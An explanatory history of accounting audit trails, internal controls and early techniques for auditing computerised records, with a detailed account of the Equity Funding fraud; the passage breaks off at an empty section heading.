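# Computerised accounting audit trails and Sarbanes-Oxley IT controls as a precedent for overseeing opaque automated systems

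## Audit trails and internal controls before the computer

An audit trail is the chain of records that lets a reader trace a reported total back to single transactions, and a transaction forward to the total. Companies kept these records on paper long before they had computers, and outside auditors depended on them. Businesses began moving their ledgers onto computers in 1954, and auditors had to learn to trust, test or bypass programs whose workings they could not see on a page. Computer auditors took their ideas, and most of their vocabulary, from offices that kept records on paper. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 later required listed companies to report on their controls, including controls over their accounting programs. This history bears on whether, and under what conditions, record-keeping keeps an automated process accountable to human reviewers.

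### What an audit is for

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the shareholders and lenders who rely on those accounts can seldom check them. A financial audit gives these users an outside opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of US-listed companies and inspects their work. Its *AS 1000* (2024) requires the auditor to be independent of the company and to obtain reasonable assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of assurance, that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The auditor's opinion covers the accounts as a whole and does not certify each entry or judge how well the managers run the business.

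A misstatement is material if it is large or serious enough to influence the decisions of a reasonable investor. An error of $10,000 matters a great deal to a corner shop but hardly at all to a company that owes its suppliers $33 million. A small sum may still be material, for example if it turns a reported loss into a profit. The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, on evaluating audit results, has a separate appendix on such qualitative factors.

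Auditors treat fraud and honest error alike when deciding how thoroughly to look for misstatements. The PCAOB's older *AU Section 312* distinguished between them only in how the auditor should respond to a misstatement already found. That seems sensible, because a clerk's $500 error is probably just a slip, while a $500 fraud by a finance director puts in doubt everything else the director has signed.

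### One invoice, traced in both directions

Suppose a manufacturer in 1950 receives 40,000 supplier invoices a year, about 160 each working day, and handles them all on paper. It needs 500 pump housings at $20 each. The purchasing clerk sends the supplier a numbered order for $10,000 and keeps a copy. When the goods arrive, a storekeeper counts them and signs the delivery note. A few days later the supplier's invoice for $10,000 comes in the post. Accountants call papers like these source documents because they record the transaction where it begins.

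A clerk in the accounts office checks that the $10,000 invoice for the pump housings agrees with the order and the delivery note, initials it and enters it in the purchases journal, which lists transactions by date. Another clerk copies the entry into the ledger, which groups the same transactions by account, so the supplier's page now shows $10,000 more owing. At the end of the month, the journal's total goes into the general ledger, which summarises the whole company's accounts. At the end of the year, the general ledger shows, say, $33 million owing to suppliers, about a month's purchases, and that figure goes into the published balance sheet. It includes the $10,000 if the company has not yet paid for the pump housings.

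An auditor can follow the same trail in reverse. He starts with the $33 million, asks for the list of supplier balances that add up to it, picks one supplier and finds the $10,000 entry. The entry has a journal page number beside it, and that journal page lists an invoice number. He uses the invoice number to search the filing cabinet and check whether the invoice, the order and the signed delivery note are there.

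Tracing backward from the ledger finds entries that should not be there, such as an invented invoice, an invoice entered twice, or a $1,000 bill recorded as $10,000. It cannot find an invoice that was lost before anyone entered it, because nothing in the ledger leads to it. To find that one, the auditor has to take a batch of delivery notes from the store and trace each of them forward to the ledger. If a delivery was never recorded, the company owes more than it reports.

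The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current US standard on audit evidence, lists "existence or occurrence" and "completeness" as separate claims that managers make when they publish accounts. The first is that recorded items are real, and the second is that nothing is missing. The Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015) uses supplier debts as an example. An auditor who suspects that the debts are too high may usefully test the recorded ones. One who suspects that they are too low would learn nothing from that test and should look instead at unpaid invoices, suppliers' own statements, payments after the year end and receiving reports that match no invoice.

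Both traces rely entirely on the company's own files. If a dishonest manager forges the order, the delivery note and the invoice, the backward trace ends at a consistent set of papers. If the goods came in without paperwork, the forward trace has no starting point. Auditors therefore look for evidence outside the files, by writing to the supplier to ask what the company owes or by counting the pump housings in the store. The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained second hand. It does not require auditors to be experts in forgery, but they must do more work when something suggests that a document is false. Because an audit trail only connects records to other records, auditors still need outside evidence to check those records against the actual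 goods and debts, even when the records are electronic.

The name "audit trail" is a little misleading, as Gordon Davis (1968) pointed out in *Auditing & EDP*, a handbook on electronic data processing (EDP) written with a task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Managers use the trail far more often than auditors do, for example, when a customer wants a copy of an old invoice or the head of a division wants to know what is in his entertainment account. In a paper office, Davis noted, keeping the trail for auditors took no extra work, because the business needed every part of it anyway.

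### Internal control, and the people above it

An internal control is a procedure inside a company meant to prevent or detect errors and fraud in its records. One example is the clerk's comparison of the three papers. Another is the numbering of orders, so that a missing order leaves a gap in the sequence. The controls that affect the reliability of the published accounts are together called internal control over financial reporting.

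Much of the protection in the paper office came from segregation of duties, splitting a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. In the example, one employee orders, another receives, others keep the books, and the treasurer signs the cheque. An accounts clerk who wants to enter a false invoice for $10,000 also needs an order that he cannot issue and a delivery note in someone else's handwriting. Two people who trust each other can still defeat the arrangement, and a small office may not have enough staff to try it.

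Senior managers can also bypass controls that bind everyone else, which is known as management override. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, managers have a unique ability to commit fraud because they can often manipulate the records directly or through others. An earlier PCAOB wording adds that managers may override controls that otherwise appear to work, which matters for anyone who tests controls.

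Suppose that in late December the finance director tells the clerks to leave 300 invoices of $10,000 each in a drawer until January. The year-end balance sheet then omits $3 million of debt. In January the clerks match, initial and enter all the invoices correctly. An auditor who traces entries backward from the December ledger finds nothing wrong, because the missing invoices are not in it. Tracing forward from December's delivery notes would reveal the omission, unless the director has hidden the notes too.

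The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* lists work that auditors must do to address the risk of managers overriding controls, regardless of how the auditors rate those controls. This includes searching journal entries and adjustments for signs of fraud and reviewing managers' estimates for bias. Such work can find traces of an override after the event but does little to prevent one.

### Why good controls mean fewer checks

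An auditor could not examine all of 40,000 paper invoices, so he chose which to check, and his choice depended on his opinion of the company's controls. Davis cites the profession's rule, as it stood in 1963, that the auditor studies the company's internal control and uses that study to decide how extensive his other tests should be.

The other tests are substantive tests, which check the recorded amounts themselves rather than the controls that produced them. Writing to the supplier to confirm the $10,000 is a substantive test. Looking for the clerk's initials on a sample of invoices is a test of a control, and a fairly weak one, since initials don't prove that the person who signed checked anything. The auditor gets better evidence by repeating the clerk's comparison of the three papers himself.

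The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) sets out the reasoning in terms of risk. Inherent risk is the chance that an item is materially wrong before any control acts on it. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures then miss it. The standard leaves the relation in words, but textbooks commonly write it as a product:

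audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For example, an auditor might accept an audit risk of 5% and cautiously set inherent risk at 100%. If he does not rely on the controls, control risk is also 100%, and detection risk can be no higher than 5%. If he has tested the controls and sets control risk at 20%, he can accept a detection risk of 25%, because 20% of 25% is 5%.

Trusting the controls reduces the auditor's hours of work. Suppose that 1% of the recorded invoices are false. A random sample of *n* invoices then misses all the false ones with a probability of about 0.99 to the power *n*. The auditor must sample 299 invoices to bring that probability below 5%, but only 138 to bring it below 25%. An auditor who trusts the controls enough to accept the higher risk can therefore check less than half as many invoices.

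The saving depends on testing the controls, which AS 1101 requires of any auditor who relies on them to set control risk below the maximum. The 20% is also a judgement, even though the arithmetic that follows it looks exact. It would be badly wrong for the finance director's drawer, because every control over the clerks could pass its test while the debts stayed out of the books.

### The example company buys a computer

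With a computer, the same manufacturer still receives 40,000 supplier invoices a year. If they average $10,000, they cover $400 million of goods. Software matches each invoice against the order and the delivery note, and accepts it for payment if the amount is within 1% of what those documents support. For a $10,000 order, the software accepts an invoice for $10,100 but holds one for $10,150 for a person to review.

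The match is an application control, a check built into one program. In some ways it is better than the clerk, because it runs on every invoice without lapses in attention. Davis thought that computer checks could in most cases go further than manual ones. But the match also passes any overcharge within its tolerance. If every supplier learned of the tolerance and added 1% to each bill, the company would lose $4 million a year and the software would report no exceptions.

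A program also handles only the cases that someone foresaw. Davis gives the example of a clerk who is pricing a shipping document and cannot find an item on the price list. Even the most junior clerk will normally notice and ask. A computer may send the customer an invoice for $0 and update the books to match, unless a programmer has written an instruction for items missing from the list.

General IT controls are controls over the environment in which all programs run, chiefly program changes, access and operations. If someone changes the matching program's tolerance from 1% to 10%, the match still runs on all 40,000 invoices and produces a clean result, but bills for $11,000 now pass against orders for $10,000. The risks listed in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* include unauthorised changes to programs, and IT staff having more access than their duties require, which breaks down the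 segregation of duties. Someone with enough access can also bypass the application's checks by altering financial records directly or with a script, and the AUASB (2021) describes database-level controls against this. An auditor who relies on the matching software therefore also relies on the controls around it, and tests of program changes and access became a large part of audit work after Sarbanes-Oxley.

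### What the computer removed

Handwriting was the first safeguard lost when records moved to computers. In a bound ledger, an erasure leaves a mark, and colleagues recognise each other's handwriting. On the disk files Davis described, an update physically replaced the record's previous contents. Where staff typed transactions directly into the computer, there might be no source document either, though he observed that managers usually wanted a file of all input that identified the device and the person.

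Companies could also drop the intermediate books, because a computer does not need a journal to produce a balance. Its master file might hold only the current figure for each supplier, without the amounts behind it. A company could still get a list of transactions, but someone had to request it and accept the cost. The remaining records were on magnetic tape or disk, which nobody could read without the computer and a program. The audit trail had been a by-product of clerical work, but now it depended on a decision by the system's designer.

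In the old office, each invoice had also passed through several clerks, who each knew enough to notice something odd. The computer concentrated that work in a small staff, some of whom understood the whole process and could also alter it. Davis reports that a former timekeeper who both programmed and operated a computer manipulated payroll data in his own favour without changing the control totals.

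In another of his cases, a programmer at a firm that processed data for a bank had written the program that listed overdrawn accounts, and he sometimes operated the computer too. While working as operator, he patched the program to skip his own account, which he then overdrew. The fraud was discovered only because the computer broke down and people had to compile the list by hand.

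## 1954 to the early 1980s: auditing around the computer and through it

Auditors in the 1950s and 1960s worked mostly from printed lists, even though a list of overdrawn accounts with one account missing looks the same as a complete one. Given the systems of the time, this was less careless than it sounds.

The first commercially available computer went into use in 1951 and the first business installation followed in 1954, but Davis dates the popular business machines to the early 1960s. More than half of the computers that companies were using in mid-1967 had been installed in the previous three years. Large machines were very expensive. According to ISACA's *Computer Technology and Auditing*, a short history from the professional association of IT auditors, a Univac 1108 with half a megabyte of memory cost $1.6 million in 1968. When Davis's handbook came out that year, many auditors were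 only beginning to encounter computers, and relatively few had any training in them.

### Why auditors began with the printouts

The first business systems mostly took over clerks' work and printed much the same journals and ledgers as before, so an auditor could treat the computer as a black box. This is called auditing around the computer. Davis draws the computer as a box marked "processing", with a known input and a known output. The auditor infers what must have happened inside the box for that input to give that output. In practice, he traces entries in both directions between the printed reports and the source documents, and recalculates a sample by hand.

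Auditors found it hard to examine what happened inside a computer. Haskins & Sells' *Internal control in electronic accounting systems* (1965), an accounting firm's handbook, explains that nobody could find out what a computer did by watching it, as an auditor might watch a clerk. To read a program, an auditor had to translate coded instructions into plain language, and programmers tended to skip the plain-language explanations that would have helped. The firm still wanted auditors to start from the documentation, as they always had, but let each auditor judge how deeply to examine the program documentation.

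The firm also wrote that ledgers on magnetic tape were "posted" by first erasing the previous balance. According to Davis, however, an update read the old reel and produced a new one, so the old balances lasted as long as the company kept the old reel.

Davis thought that auditors could work from printouts where a company collected its transactions in batches, recorded them on paper before punching them onto cards, and printed results often, sometimes at every run. This was difficult where the computer printed only a summary. In one of his examples, an insurance company calculates at each month end how much of its premium income relates to cover it has yet to provide. The computer processes every policy on file but prints only the total, which the company uses to adjust its general ledger. The auditor therefore can't trace the total to individual policies from the printout. Systems that posted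 a transaction to several files at once, with no printout in between, caused similar trouble.

Davis warned that even plentiful printouts could not reveal a missing control. Computers of the period produced error listings, which showed each transaction that a program had rejected and the reason. If the listing includes a time card for 95 hours in a week, the program evidently has a limit on hours. If it includes no such card, the program may have a limit that nobody exceeded, or it may have no limit. The auditor learns that the limit is missing only if his tracing happens to turn up a 95-hour card that the program accepted. Davis was not very worried about this gap, because he expected batch totals and other checks outside the program to catch many of the errors that a missing check would let in.

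Davis avoided the phrases "auditing around the computer" and "auditing through the computer" because he thought they misled people. The first could suggest that an auditor might ignore the machine, when he always had to consider the controls surrounding it, such as who could change the programs and who dealt with rejected items. Davis preferred to ask whether the auditor used the computer in his tests, a choice he based on cost and effectiveness. The older terms survived, although they blur the distinction, clear in his chapters, between using a computer to test the company's program and using it to read the company's records. An auditor can learn little about one from a good result on the other.

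### Why the audit trail survived

Some writers on auditing had expected computers to do away with the audit trail. Davis found that the changes had come slowly and that these writers had often exaggerated them. Most systems still produced enough printed records for an auditor to work in a fairly conventional way, because managers needed those records as much as they had before computers.

The audit trail did take new forms. In some systems the master file held only current balances, so anyone who wanted the history had to search the transaction listings, perhaps day by day. Other systems made the search quicker by keeping with each balance a reference to every batch that had changed it.

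An audit trail kept because managers want it will be best in the areas they ask about most. For example, an insurer's staff often need to look up a customer's payments, but they have little reason to ask how one policy contributed to the month-end total of unearned premiums. Davis therefore recommended that auditors review new systems before companies used them, when adding a listing was still easy.

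In February 1964 the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, issued guidelines on computerised accounting records in Revenue Procedure 64-12, which Davis reprints. The agency warned that tracing a transaction through a computer system might be impossible unless the system was designed to allow it. It asked companies to print a general ledger, with references to its sources, for each tax reporting period. Inspectors had to be able to trace any transaction in both directions. If a company did not print its transactions as it processed them, its system had to be able to reconstruct them later.

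The guidelines also asked for a description of the programs and their controls, including important changes and the dates they took effect. This was an early request for a record of program changes as well as transactions. But the record depended on the company to write the changes down, and the programmer who patched the overdraft list to hide his own account is unlikely to have logged the patch.

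### A payroll checked by totals

Davis's payroll case shows how a batch system guarded against lost data. Before anyone punches a card, a clerk adds up a batch of time sheets on an adding machine and notes two control totals. The first is the record count, which is the number of employees in the batch. The second is the hash total, a sum used only as a check, which in this case is the sum of the hours worked. In a stock file it might be the sum of the part numbers.

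The first computer run copies the cards to tape, recalculates both totals and reports any batch that disagrees with the clerk's figures. Later runs sort the records, look for invalid entries and calculate the pay. The totals are carried forward through these runs and adjusted for any records that the computer rejects. The fifth run prints the cheques.

Suppose a batch covers four employees, each paid $3.00 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours. The last column gives their pay if the programmer forgot the overtime premium.

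| Employee number | Hours | Correct pay | Pay without the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | 40 | $120.00 | $120.00 |
| 1057 | 38 | $114.00 | $114.00 |
| 1063 | 45 | $142.50 | $135.00 |
| 1088 | 40 | $120.00 | $120.00 |
| Total | 163 | $496.50 | $489.00 |

The clerk's control totals are 4 records and 163 hours. If a fault makes the program skip the last record, it processes 3 records and 123 hours. Neither total matches the clerk's, so someone has to look for employee 1088's record.

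The control totals do not catch the missing overtime premium. The program still reads 4 records and 163 hours, so both totals agree. In Davis's case, the pay calculation also passes the payroll total to the run that prints the cheques. That total contains the same error as the cheques, so both come to $489.00 and the check succeeds. Control totals of this kind can show that no record went missing between steps, but they do not test whether the program calculated correctly at any step.

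They can also miss errors in the data. If a clerk loses the card for employee 1088 and punches the card for 1042 twice, the batch still has 4 records and 163 hours. A sum of the employee numbers would reveal the error, because it would be 4,204 instead of 4,250. A later check for duplicate records in Davis's system should also catch it.

An auditor working around the computer has a fair chance of finding the overtime error because he recalculates some employees' pay by hand. But if only 3 of 300 employees worked overtime that week, a random sample of 30 would miss all three about 73% of the time. Davis therefore told auditors to choose employees from every group whose pay the program calculated differently. This is sensible advice, but an auditor can follow it only if he already knows which calculations the black box contains.

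### Test decks

An auditor who wanted to audit through the computer could start with a test deck. The deck was a set of made-up transactions, often on punched cards in the 1960s, that he ran through the company's own program. He first read the program's documentation and listed the valid and invalid conditions it should handle. He then worked out by hand what the program should do with each one, watched the cards being run, and compared the results. The cards needed master records to act on, and Davis recommended that beginners use copies of real records or a small simulated file. One company used 24 simulated records to represent a file of 20,000 employees.

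A test deck can be small because a program treats every transaction of the same type in the same way, so one card of each type is enough. An auditor has to check many of a clerk's calculations, because a clerk who gets one right may get the next one wrong.

The types are hard to identify. Davis gives the example of a card that changes an employee's hourly rate. The program checks that the new rate is no more than $10, that the old rate on the card matches the file, that the new rate differs from the old one, that the name matches and that the date is valid. Each of the five checks can pass or fail, so there are 32 combinations. Six cards are enough, one with no faults and one for each fault, because the program rejects any card with at least one fault.

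Those six cards test the five checks that the auditor knows about. If the program also contains an instruction to accept any rate for employee 1063, the cards will reveal it only if one of them happens to use that number. Honest mistakes can be just as hard to find. Davis mentions a large payroll program that worked for several years and then failed because two newly married women, whose records were next to each other in the file, changed their names in the same run. A large program may have thousands of possible paths, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could test every set of conditions in advance.

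Even a thorough test deck can only show how the program the auditor tested behaved at the time he tested it. Davis called this "the problem of the program". In the overdraft case, if the library copy was clean, a test deck run on that copy would have given perfect results.

Davis suggested two ways to obtain the right program. The auditor could ask the company's tape librarian for it without warning, or he could have the operators leave it in the computer after a regular run and immediately run his test cards. The second way protects better against a patch that exists only in the running program, as long as the operator does not know the auditor is coming.

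Neither method showed which program the company had been using six months earlier. The auditor could repeat the test on unannounced visits during the year, but Davis thought this seldom practical for an outside auditor. He could also examine the company's controls over program changes. If the company documented and approved each change, kept programmers away from the computer and recorded every release of a program tape from the library, the auditor might infer that the program he had tested was the one in use all year. That inference depended on his assessment of the company's staff and procedures.

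### Dummy records in the live system

Another approach was to run the test during the company's ordinary processing. The auditor added a few fictitious records to the live master file, perhaps for employees in a nonexistent department, and sent test transactions to them along with the real ones. Auditors came to call this an integrated test facility. Because the test ran during regular processing, the auditor did not have to prove that the program he tested was the one the company actually used.

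Davis describes a test of this kind at a large manufacturer's plant, where an automatic system recorded the working time of 11,600 employees. Employees put plastic badges and punched job cards into recording devices around the shops, and the computer used the data for attendance reports, payroll and job costs. The auditors made badges for fictitious employees and added matching records to the master file. They entered 42 test transactions at the recorders in two shops, on day and night shifts. The fictitious employees included one who arrived late, one who started a job without clocking in and one who worked on into the next shift. The data processing supervisors knew roughly what was happening but not which transactions to expect. The foremen learned of the test only after questioning the strange entries on their attendance reports.

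The system handled all but two of the transactions correctly. One problem arose on the shop floor, where the company had changed the format of its "leave early" cards without collecting all the old ones from a rack, so the computer was rejecting valid transactions. The other was a programming error. The program failed to process the last employee in the file whenever the second-to-last had an exception, such as a late arrival. The auditors found this because their dummy records were the last in the file and the second-to-last one had an exception. Davis suspected that many systems had similar errors and admitted that a test would not necessarily find them.

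The auditors then tested the payroll programs with 196 more transactions, including one in which an employee charged working hours while on holiday and another in which a former employee asked for an advance on his wages. For this test they asked the librarian for the program tapes without warning and traced the reels' serial numbers to the library's records. The results were good, although some of the company's documentation and its own test data were out of date.

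Dummy records are good evidence that the live system handles the tested cases properly on the day of the test. However, a programmer can recognise them more easily than an ordinary test deck. Davis wanted them to carry obviously false department numbers so that they would not be confused with real records. Anyone able to change the program could then have it calculate correctly for those departments and do something else for the rest.

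Dummy records also have drawbacks. Davis noted that staff might use them for fraud. They could presumably have the payroll pay an invented employee, for example. The test amounts can also get into management reports, and someone then has to remove them. And since the auditor's dummy records are always in good order, he learns nothing from them about real records with missing or invalid data.

### Processing the same transactions twice

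Test decks and dummy records both use invented transactions. The auditor can instead reprocess the company's real transactions under his own control and compare the results with what the company reported.

In the version Davis describes, called controlled reprocessing, the auditor reruns the transactions on a copy of the company's program that he has already tested. If the results differ, the company may have used a different program the first time. Davis also describes a related use at an insurance company, where the auditors tested the program for unearned premiums and kept a copy. At the end of the year, they had the company use that copy, under their control, to calculate the balance sheet figure, so they knew which program had produced it.

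In parallel simulation, the auditor writes a separate program, or has a specialist write it, from the rules the company says it follows. He then runs the same transactions through this program without using the company's own.

The two methods find different faults. In the payroll example, a copy of the company's program would also leave out the overtime premium and give employee 1063 the same $135.00. The results would match, and the auditor would have to rely on his earlier test of the program to find the error. A separate program written from the pay rules would produce $142.50. For the overdraft fraud, reprocessing with a clean copy would be enough if the auditor chose a day on which the programmer's account was overdrawn, because the new list would include the account and the old one would not.

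Both methods take their input from the company. If the time sheets are false, two correct programs will produce the same false payroll. The auditor's program may also contain the same error as the company's, particularly if he learned the rules from the company's programmers. When the results differ, he has to find out which program is wrong, and it may well be his own.

Davis considered reprocessing sample transactions very effective in principle. But the auditor had to arrange for copies of the transaction files before the company reused the tapes, book computer time and understand the system well enough to control the run. Davis reported that outside auditors therefore often preferred other procedures.

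### Software for reading the files

By 1968 auditors were also using computers to examine the records themselves. An audit program could add up every balance in a file, pick a random sample or list the customers who had exceeded their credit limits. It could compare the prices in the stock file with the costs used for billing, or the auditor's stock counts with the company's figures. It could also print the letters asking customers to confirm what they owed. One firm had designed a form that came out of the printer already inside its envelope.

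Davis noted that since extra calculations cost very little, the auditor might choose to check the arithmetic on all the records instead of a sample. Auditors returned to that idea on a much larger scale in the 2010s.

At first an auditor needed a new program for almost every client. Programs written for one manufacturer's computers generally would not run on another's, a program for tape probably could not read a disk, and each company arranged its records in its own way. Auditors of brokerage firms avoided this by converting each client's files to a standard tape format and running the same audit program on all of them.

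Generalised audit software went further. Davis's example is Auditape, from the accounting firm that had published the 1965 handbook. An auditor who knew little about computers could use it by filling in simple forms that specified the layout of the client's records, the fields to add up or test and the sample to draw. Staff punched this information onto cards, and the software carried out the work on any compatible computer.

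The auditor could also use an analysis program that the company had written for itself, such as one that sorted customers' debts by age. Davis recommended that the auditor obtain the source code and have it compiled separately, because an existing compiled version might contain undocumented changes.

Audit software can show whether a file adds up and its entries are complete and consistent, and it can flag unusual entries, but it cannot establish that the customers exist. Because the company supplies the file, the auditor also has to check that it is the one behind the published accounts, for instance by comparing its total with the general ledger. Auditors of the insurer Equity Funding learned in 1973 that a computer file could contain thousands of invented policies. Confirmation letters to customers are more useful than arithmetic checks for catching that kind of fraud, but the auditor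 must send them to addresses the company has not invented.

### How many auditors tested the computer

Davis's handbook did not require anyone to use these techniques, and the profession's first auditing standard on computer systems, SAS 3, did not appear until 1974. Davis described the use of test data as "severely restricted" by theoretical limits and practical difficulties. For simple systems, he thought that using the computer for the audit was generally neither necessary nor economical, and that auditing from printouts had proved satisfactory under the right conditions.

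Specialists founded the EDP Auditors Association in 1969, which became ISACA in 1994. According to ISACA, more than half a million computers were in use in the United States by the end of the 1970s, yet in a 1977 poll only 15% of corporations had an EDP audit function. The association held 34 conferences around the world during the 1980s.

The 15% refers to companies' own audit departments, not to the outside firms that audited their accounts. It is a rough guide, since ISACA does not give the size of the poll, and some of the other 85% may have had ordinary internal auditors who occasionally looked at computer systems. The low figure still matters for the problem of the program. Davis had pointed to internal auditors as the people who could feasibly run surprise tests during the year, when an outside auditor was not there, but most of the companies polled had no specialist group to run them.

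## 1964 to 1975: the Equity Funding fraud

When Equity Funding Corporation of America collapsed in April 1973, much of the press called the case a computer fraud. The Los Angeles company had published false accounts since 1964, and about two-thirds of the policies on the books of its main life insurance subsidiary did not exist. Auditors had approved the accounts every year up to 1971, and the 1972 annual report was already in printer's proofs.

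### A package of shares and insurance

Equity Funding sold mutual fund shares and life insurance together. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) gives an example in its *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975). A customer buys $1,000 of fund shares, pledges them as security for a $400 loan from the company, and uses the loan to pay the first year's premium on a life policy. In later years he buys more shares and borrows the next premium. According to Wyndham Robertson's *Fortune* article *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (1973), the customer sells enough shares after ten years to repay the loans. If the shares have done well, his insurance has cost him nothing.

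The company earned commissions on both parts of the package and counted the customers' loans as assets. Customers paid their premiums with promissory notes, so the insurance part of a genuine sale added a loan and a commission to the books without bringing in any cash, and an invented sale looked much the same.

### Loans that nobody had taken out

The fraud began with false loans. Officers recorded equal increases in customers' loans and commission income in the general ledger, which raised both assets and profit. Norman Grosman, the Touche Ross partner in charge of the audit after the collapse, described his findings in *How to audit a known fraud* (1976). Until at least 1969, the scheme required one entry a month or quarter and no computer. Its purpose was to raise the share price, which went from $6 in 1964 to a peak of $80 in 1969, according to *Equity Funding* (Flory and Cooper, 1976).

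About 49% of the loan balance was fictitious at the end of 1971, and 61% a year later. By the time the company went bankrupt, the false loans came to $62.3 million.

For years the officers hardly tried to make the individual loans add up to the ledger balance. At one point they added $2 million to the printed total, according to *United States v. Weiner* (1978), a Ninth Circuit appeal ruling on the company's auditors. No loan on the list accounted for the $2 million, so anyone who added up the loans could have found the discrepancy.

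For the 1972 audit, the company printed a better list of loans. Robertson reports that about 20,000 customers had the package, but the company planned to report 50,000. The computer listed the genuine loans repeatedly until they added up to the ledger balance. To hide the repeats, the company left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Three digits allow only 1,000 different numbers, so each number would appear about 50 times in a list of 50,000 loans even if every loan were real.

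The auditors picked 2,000 loans from the list to confirm with the borrowers. A conspirator ran the sample back through the computer to find the repeats. For those, the company supplied the names and addresses of employees or friends whom it could rely on to confirm the loans.

### Policies sold on to other insurers

The second scheme took place at Equity Funding Life Insurance Company, which the group had bought in 1967. The AICPA committee dates the first false policies to 1969, while Robertson dates them to 1970. An insurer has little obvious reason to invent policies, because each one is a promise to pay out money. Auditors therefore did not usually ask policyholders whether their policies were real.

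The subsidiary created false policies because it could get cash for them through reinsurance. A reinsurer is another insurer that takes on a policy's future claims in return for most of its future premiums. Equity Funding's reinsurers paid about $180 for every $100 of first-year premiums. The subsidiary kept the customer's $100 as part of that price, and the reinsurer sent the other $80 in cash. If the policy was false, no customer had paid the $100, but the reinsurer still sent the $80, which the subsidiary recorded as income.

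A year later, the reinsurer expected about $90 of each $100 in renewal premiums. No customer was paying those premiums, so the subsidiary had to find the $90 itself. It raised much of the money by inventing more policies and selling those too.

Suppose the subsidiary invents policies with annual premiums of $1 million and spends the proceeds. Each year after that, it invents just enough new policies to pay the reinsurers, and no policy lapses.

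| Year | Owed to reinsurers | New false premiums needed | Total false premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| 2 | $0.90 million | $1.13 million | $2.13 million |
| 3 | $1.91 million | $2.39 million | $4.52 million |
| 4 | $4.06 million | $5.08 million | $9.60 million |
| 5 | $8.64 million | $10.80 million | $20.39 million |

The total more than doubles every year, even though paying the reinsurers uses up all the new cash. To report rising profits as well, the officers had to invent still more. Lapses and cash from other sources would slow the growth. An accountant who made a fuller estimate for Robertson calculated that $1 million in first-year premiums would require over $3.7 billion of new false insurance, measured by the sums insured, in the tenth year alone.

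At the end of 1971, about $1.3 billion of the subsidiary's $2.2 billion of insurance in force was fictitious. A year later, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion in force was fictitious, so the genuine business had grown by only about $0.2 billion.

The officers did not coordinate the two schemes. A genuine sale produced matching entries in the books of the sales company and the insurer, but the false entries did not match, and someone had to clear the differences at the end of each year. In 1972 the parent settled a $24 million debt to the insurer with bonds that did not exist. With the false loans and other items, this brought the fictitious or inflated assets to $143.4 million, about a fifth of all assets on the unpublished 1972 balance sheet.

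### What the computer did

The AICPA committee found that staff made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce the supporting detail. Their largest known use of it was in 1972, when they rebuilt the insurer's journals, policy files and general ledger for the whole year. They spread the invented business over the months because a year's worth in a single month or quarter might have aroused suspicion. An auditor who traced a total back through the rebuilt journals would have found individual entries with plausible dates.

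The computer also printed the list of repeated loans and a list of the nonexistent bonds. According to Flory and Cooper, the false policies carried secret codes, and special programs left those policies out of selected printouts, much like the patch in Davis's overdraft case. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because Grosman confirms the codes but also wrote that the fraud involved no unusual programming.

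People from outside the data processing department did much of this work, because the company gave them access to the machines, programs and files. The chief actuary, Arthur Lewis, also controlled a small IBM computer that was separate from the main operation. Some data processing employees noticed that nobody sent bills for the fast-growing business of "Department 99", where the company put its false policies. Stricter access rules would have stopped a dishonest clerk, but the managers who could have set them were running the fraud.

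The committee therefore preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud", and Grosman called the case an ordinary securities fraud. The evidence supports them, since the loan scheme ran for about five years without a computer. In the later years, though, the computer saved labour and also helped keep the fraud secret, because forging a year of journals by hand would have taken many clerks, any of whom might have talked.

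### Forged files and a false bank

When auditors picked a false policy and asked for its papers, staff forged an application, a medical report and a copy of the policy, or handed over the papers of a genuine policy that had ended. In an office a couple of miles from headquarters, a few young women who seem not to have understood their real task made up applications and health records. The plan was to create a file for every false policy, but the work was far from finished when the fraud came out. The subsidiary also paid state taxes on the false premiums and recorded deaths among the invented policyholders.

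The bonds needed more preparation, because auditors normally confirm such holdings with the bank that keeps them. The officers rented space in Chicago under the name American National Trust, similar to that of a real bank, American National Bank and Trust Company. They sent letters there to get the post office used to the address. When the auditors asked for a confirmation, company staff addressed the request to the false bank and handed it to the auditors to post.

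An officer went to Chicago to receive the letter, which did not come for several days. The others feared that the post office had delivered it to the real bank, but the auditors had forgotten to post it. When it arrived, the officer apparently signed it and sent it back.

Auditors were already supposed to check that the addresses on confirmation requests were valid. But forged confirmations deceived auditors again decades later, at Satyam and Wirecard.

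### How the fraud came out

Ronald Secrist, a former employee whom the company had dismissed in February 1973, exposed the fraud. In early March he went to the New York insurance regulator and to Raymond Dirks, an insurance analyst. According to the Supreme Court in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), Secrist claimed that regulators had failed to act on similar charges by other employees. The Court also noted that when Dirks took the story to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, the reporter did not believe that such a massive fraud could go undetected.

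The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had looked into Equity Funding in late 1971. SEC chairman Ray Garrett (1973) defended the agency's record to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*. SEC staff had questioned current and former financial officers, who reported no irregularities. According to a memorandum attached to Garrett's statement, at least one of these officers withheld information and apparently tried to get money from the managers for his silence.

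Even examiners who had been warned had trouble finding the fraud in the company's records. One from Illinois began work at the life insurer on 12 March, and one from California joined on 16 March. By 30 March they had found no false policies. That afternoon, Robertson reports, Illinois examiners visited the real bank in Chicago and learned that it had never held the bonds. At about the same time, the company's auditors telephoned policyholders from some suspicious blocks of business. Of the 35 they reached, only six said they had the policies.

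### How Touche Ross sorted the records

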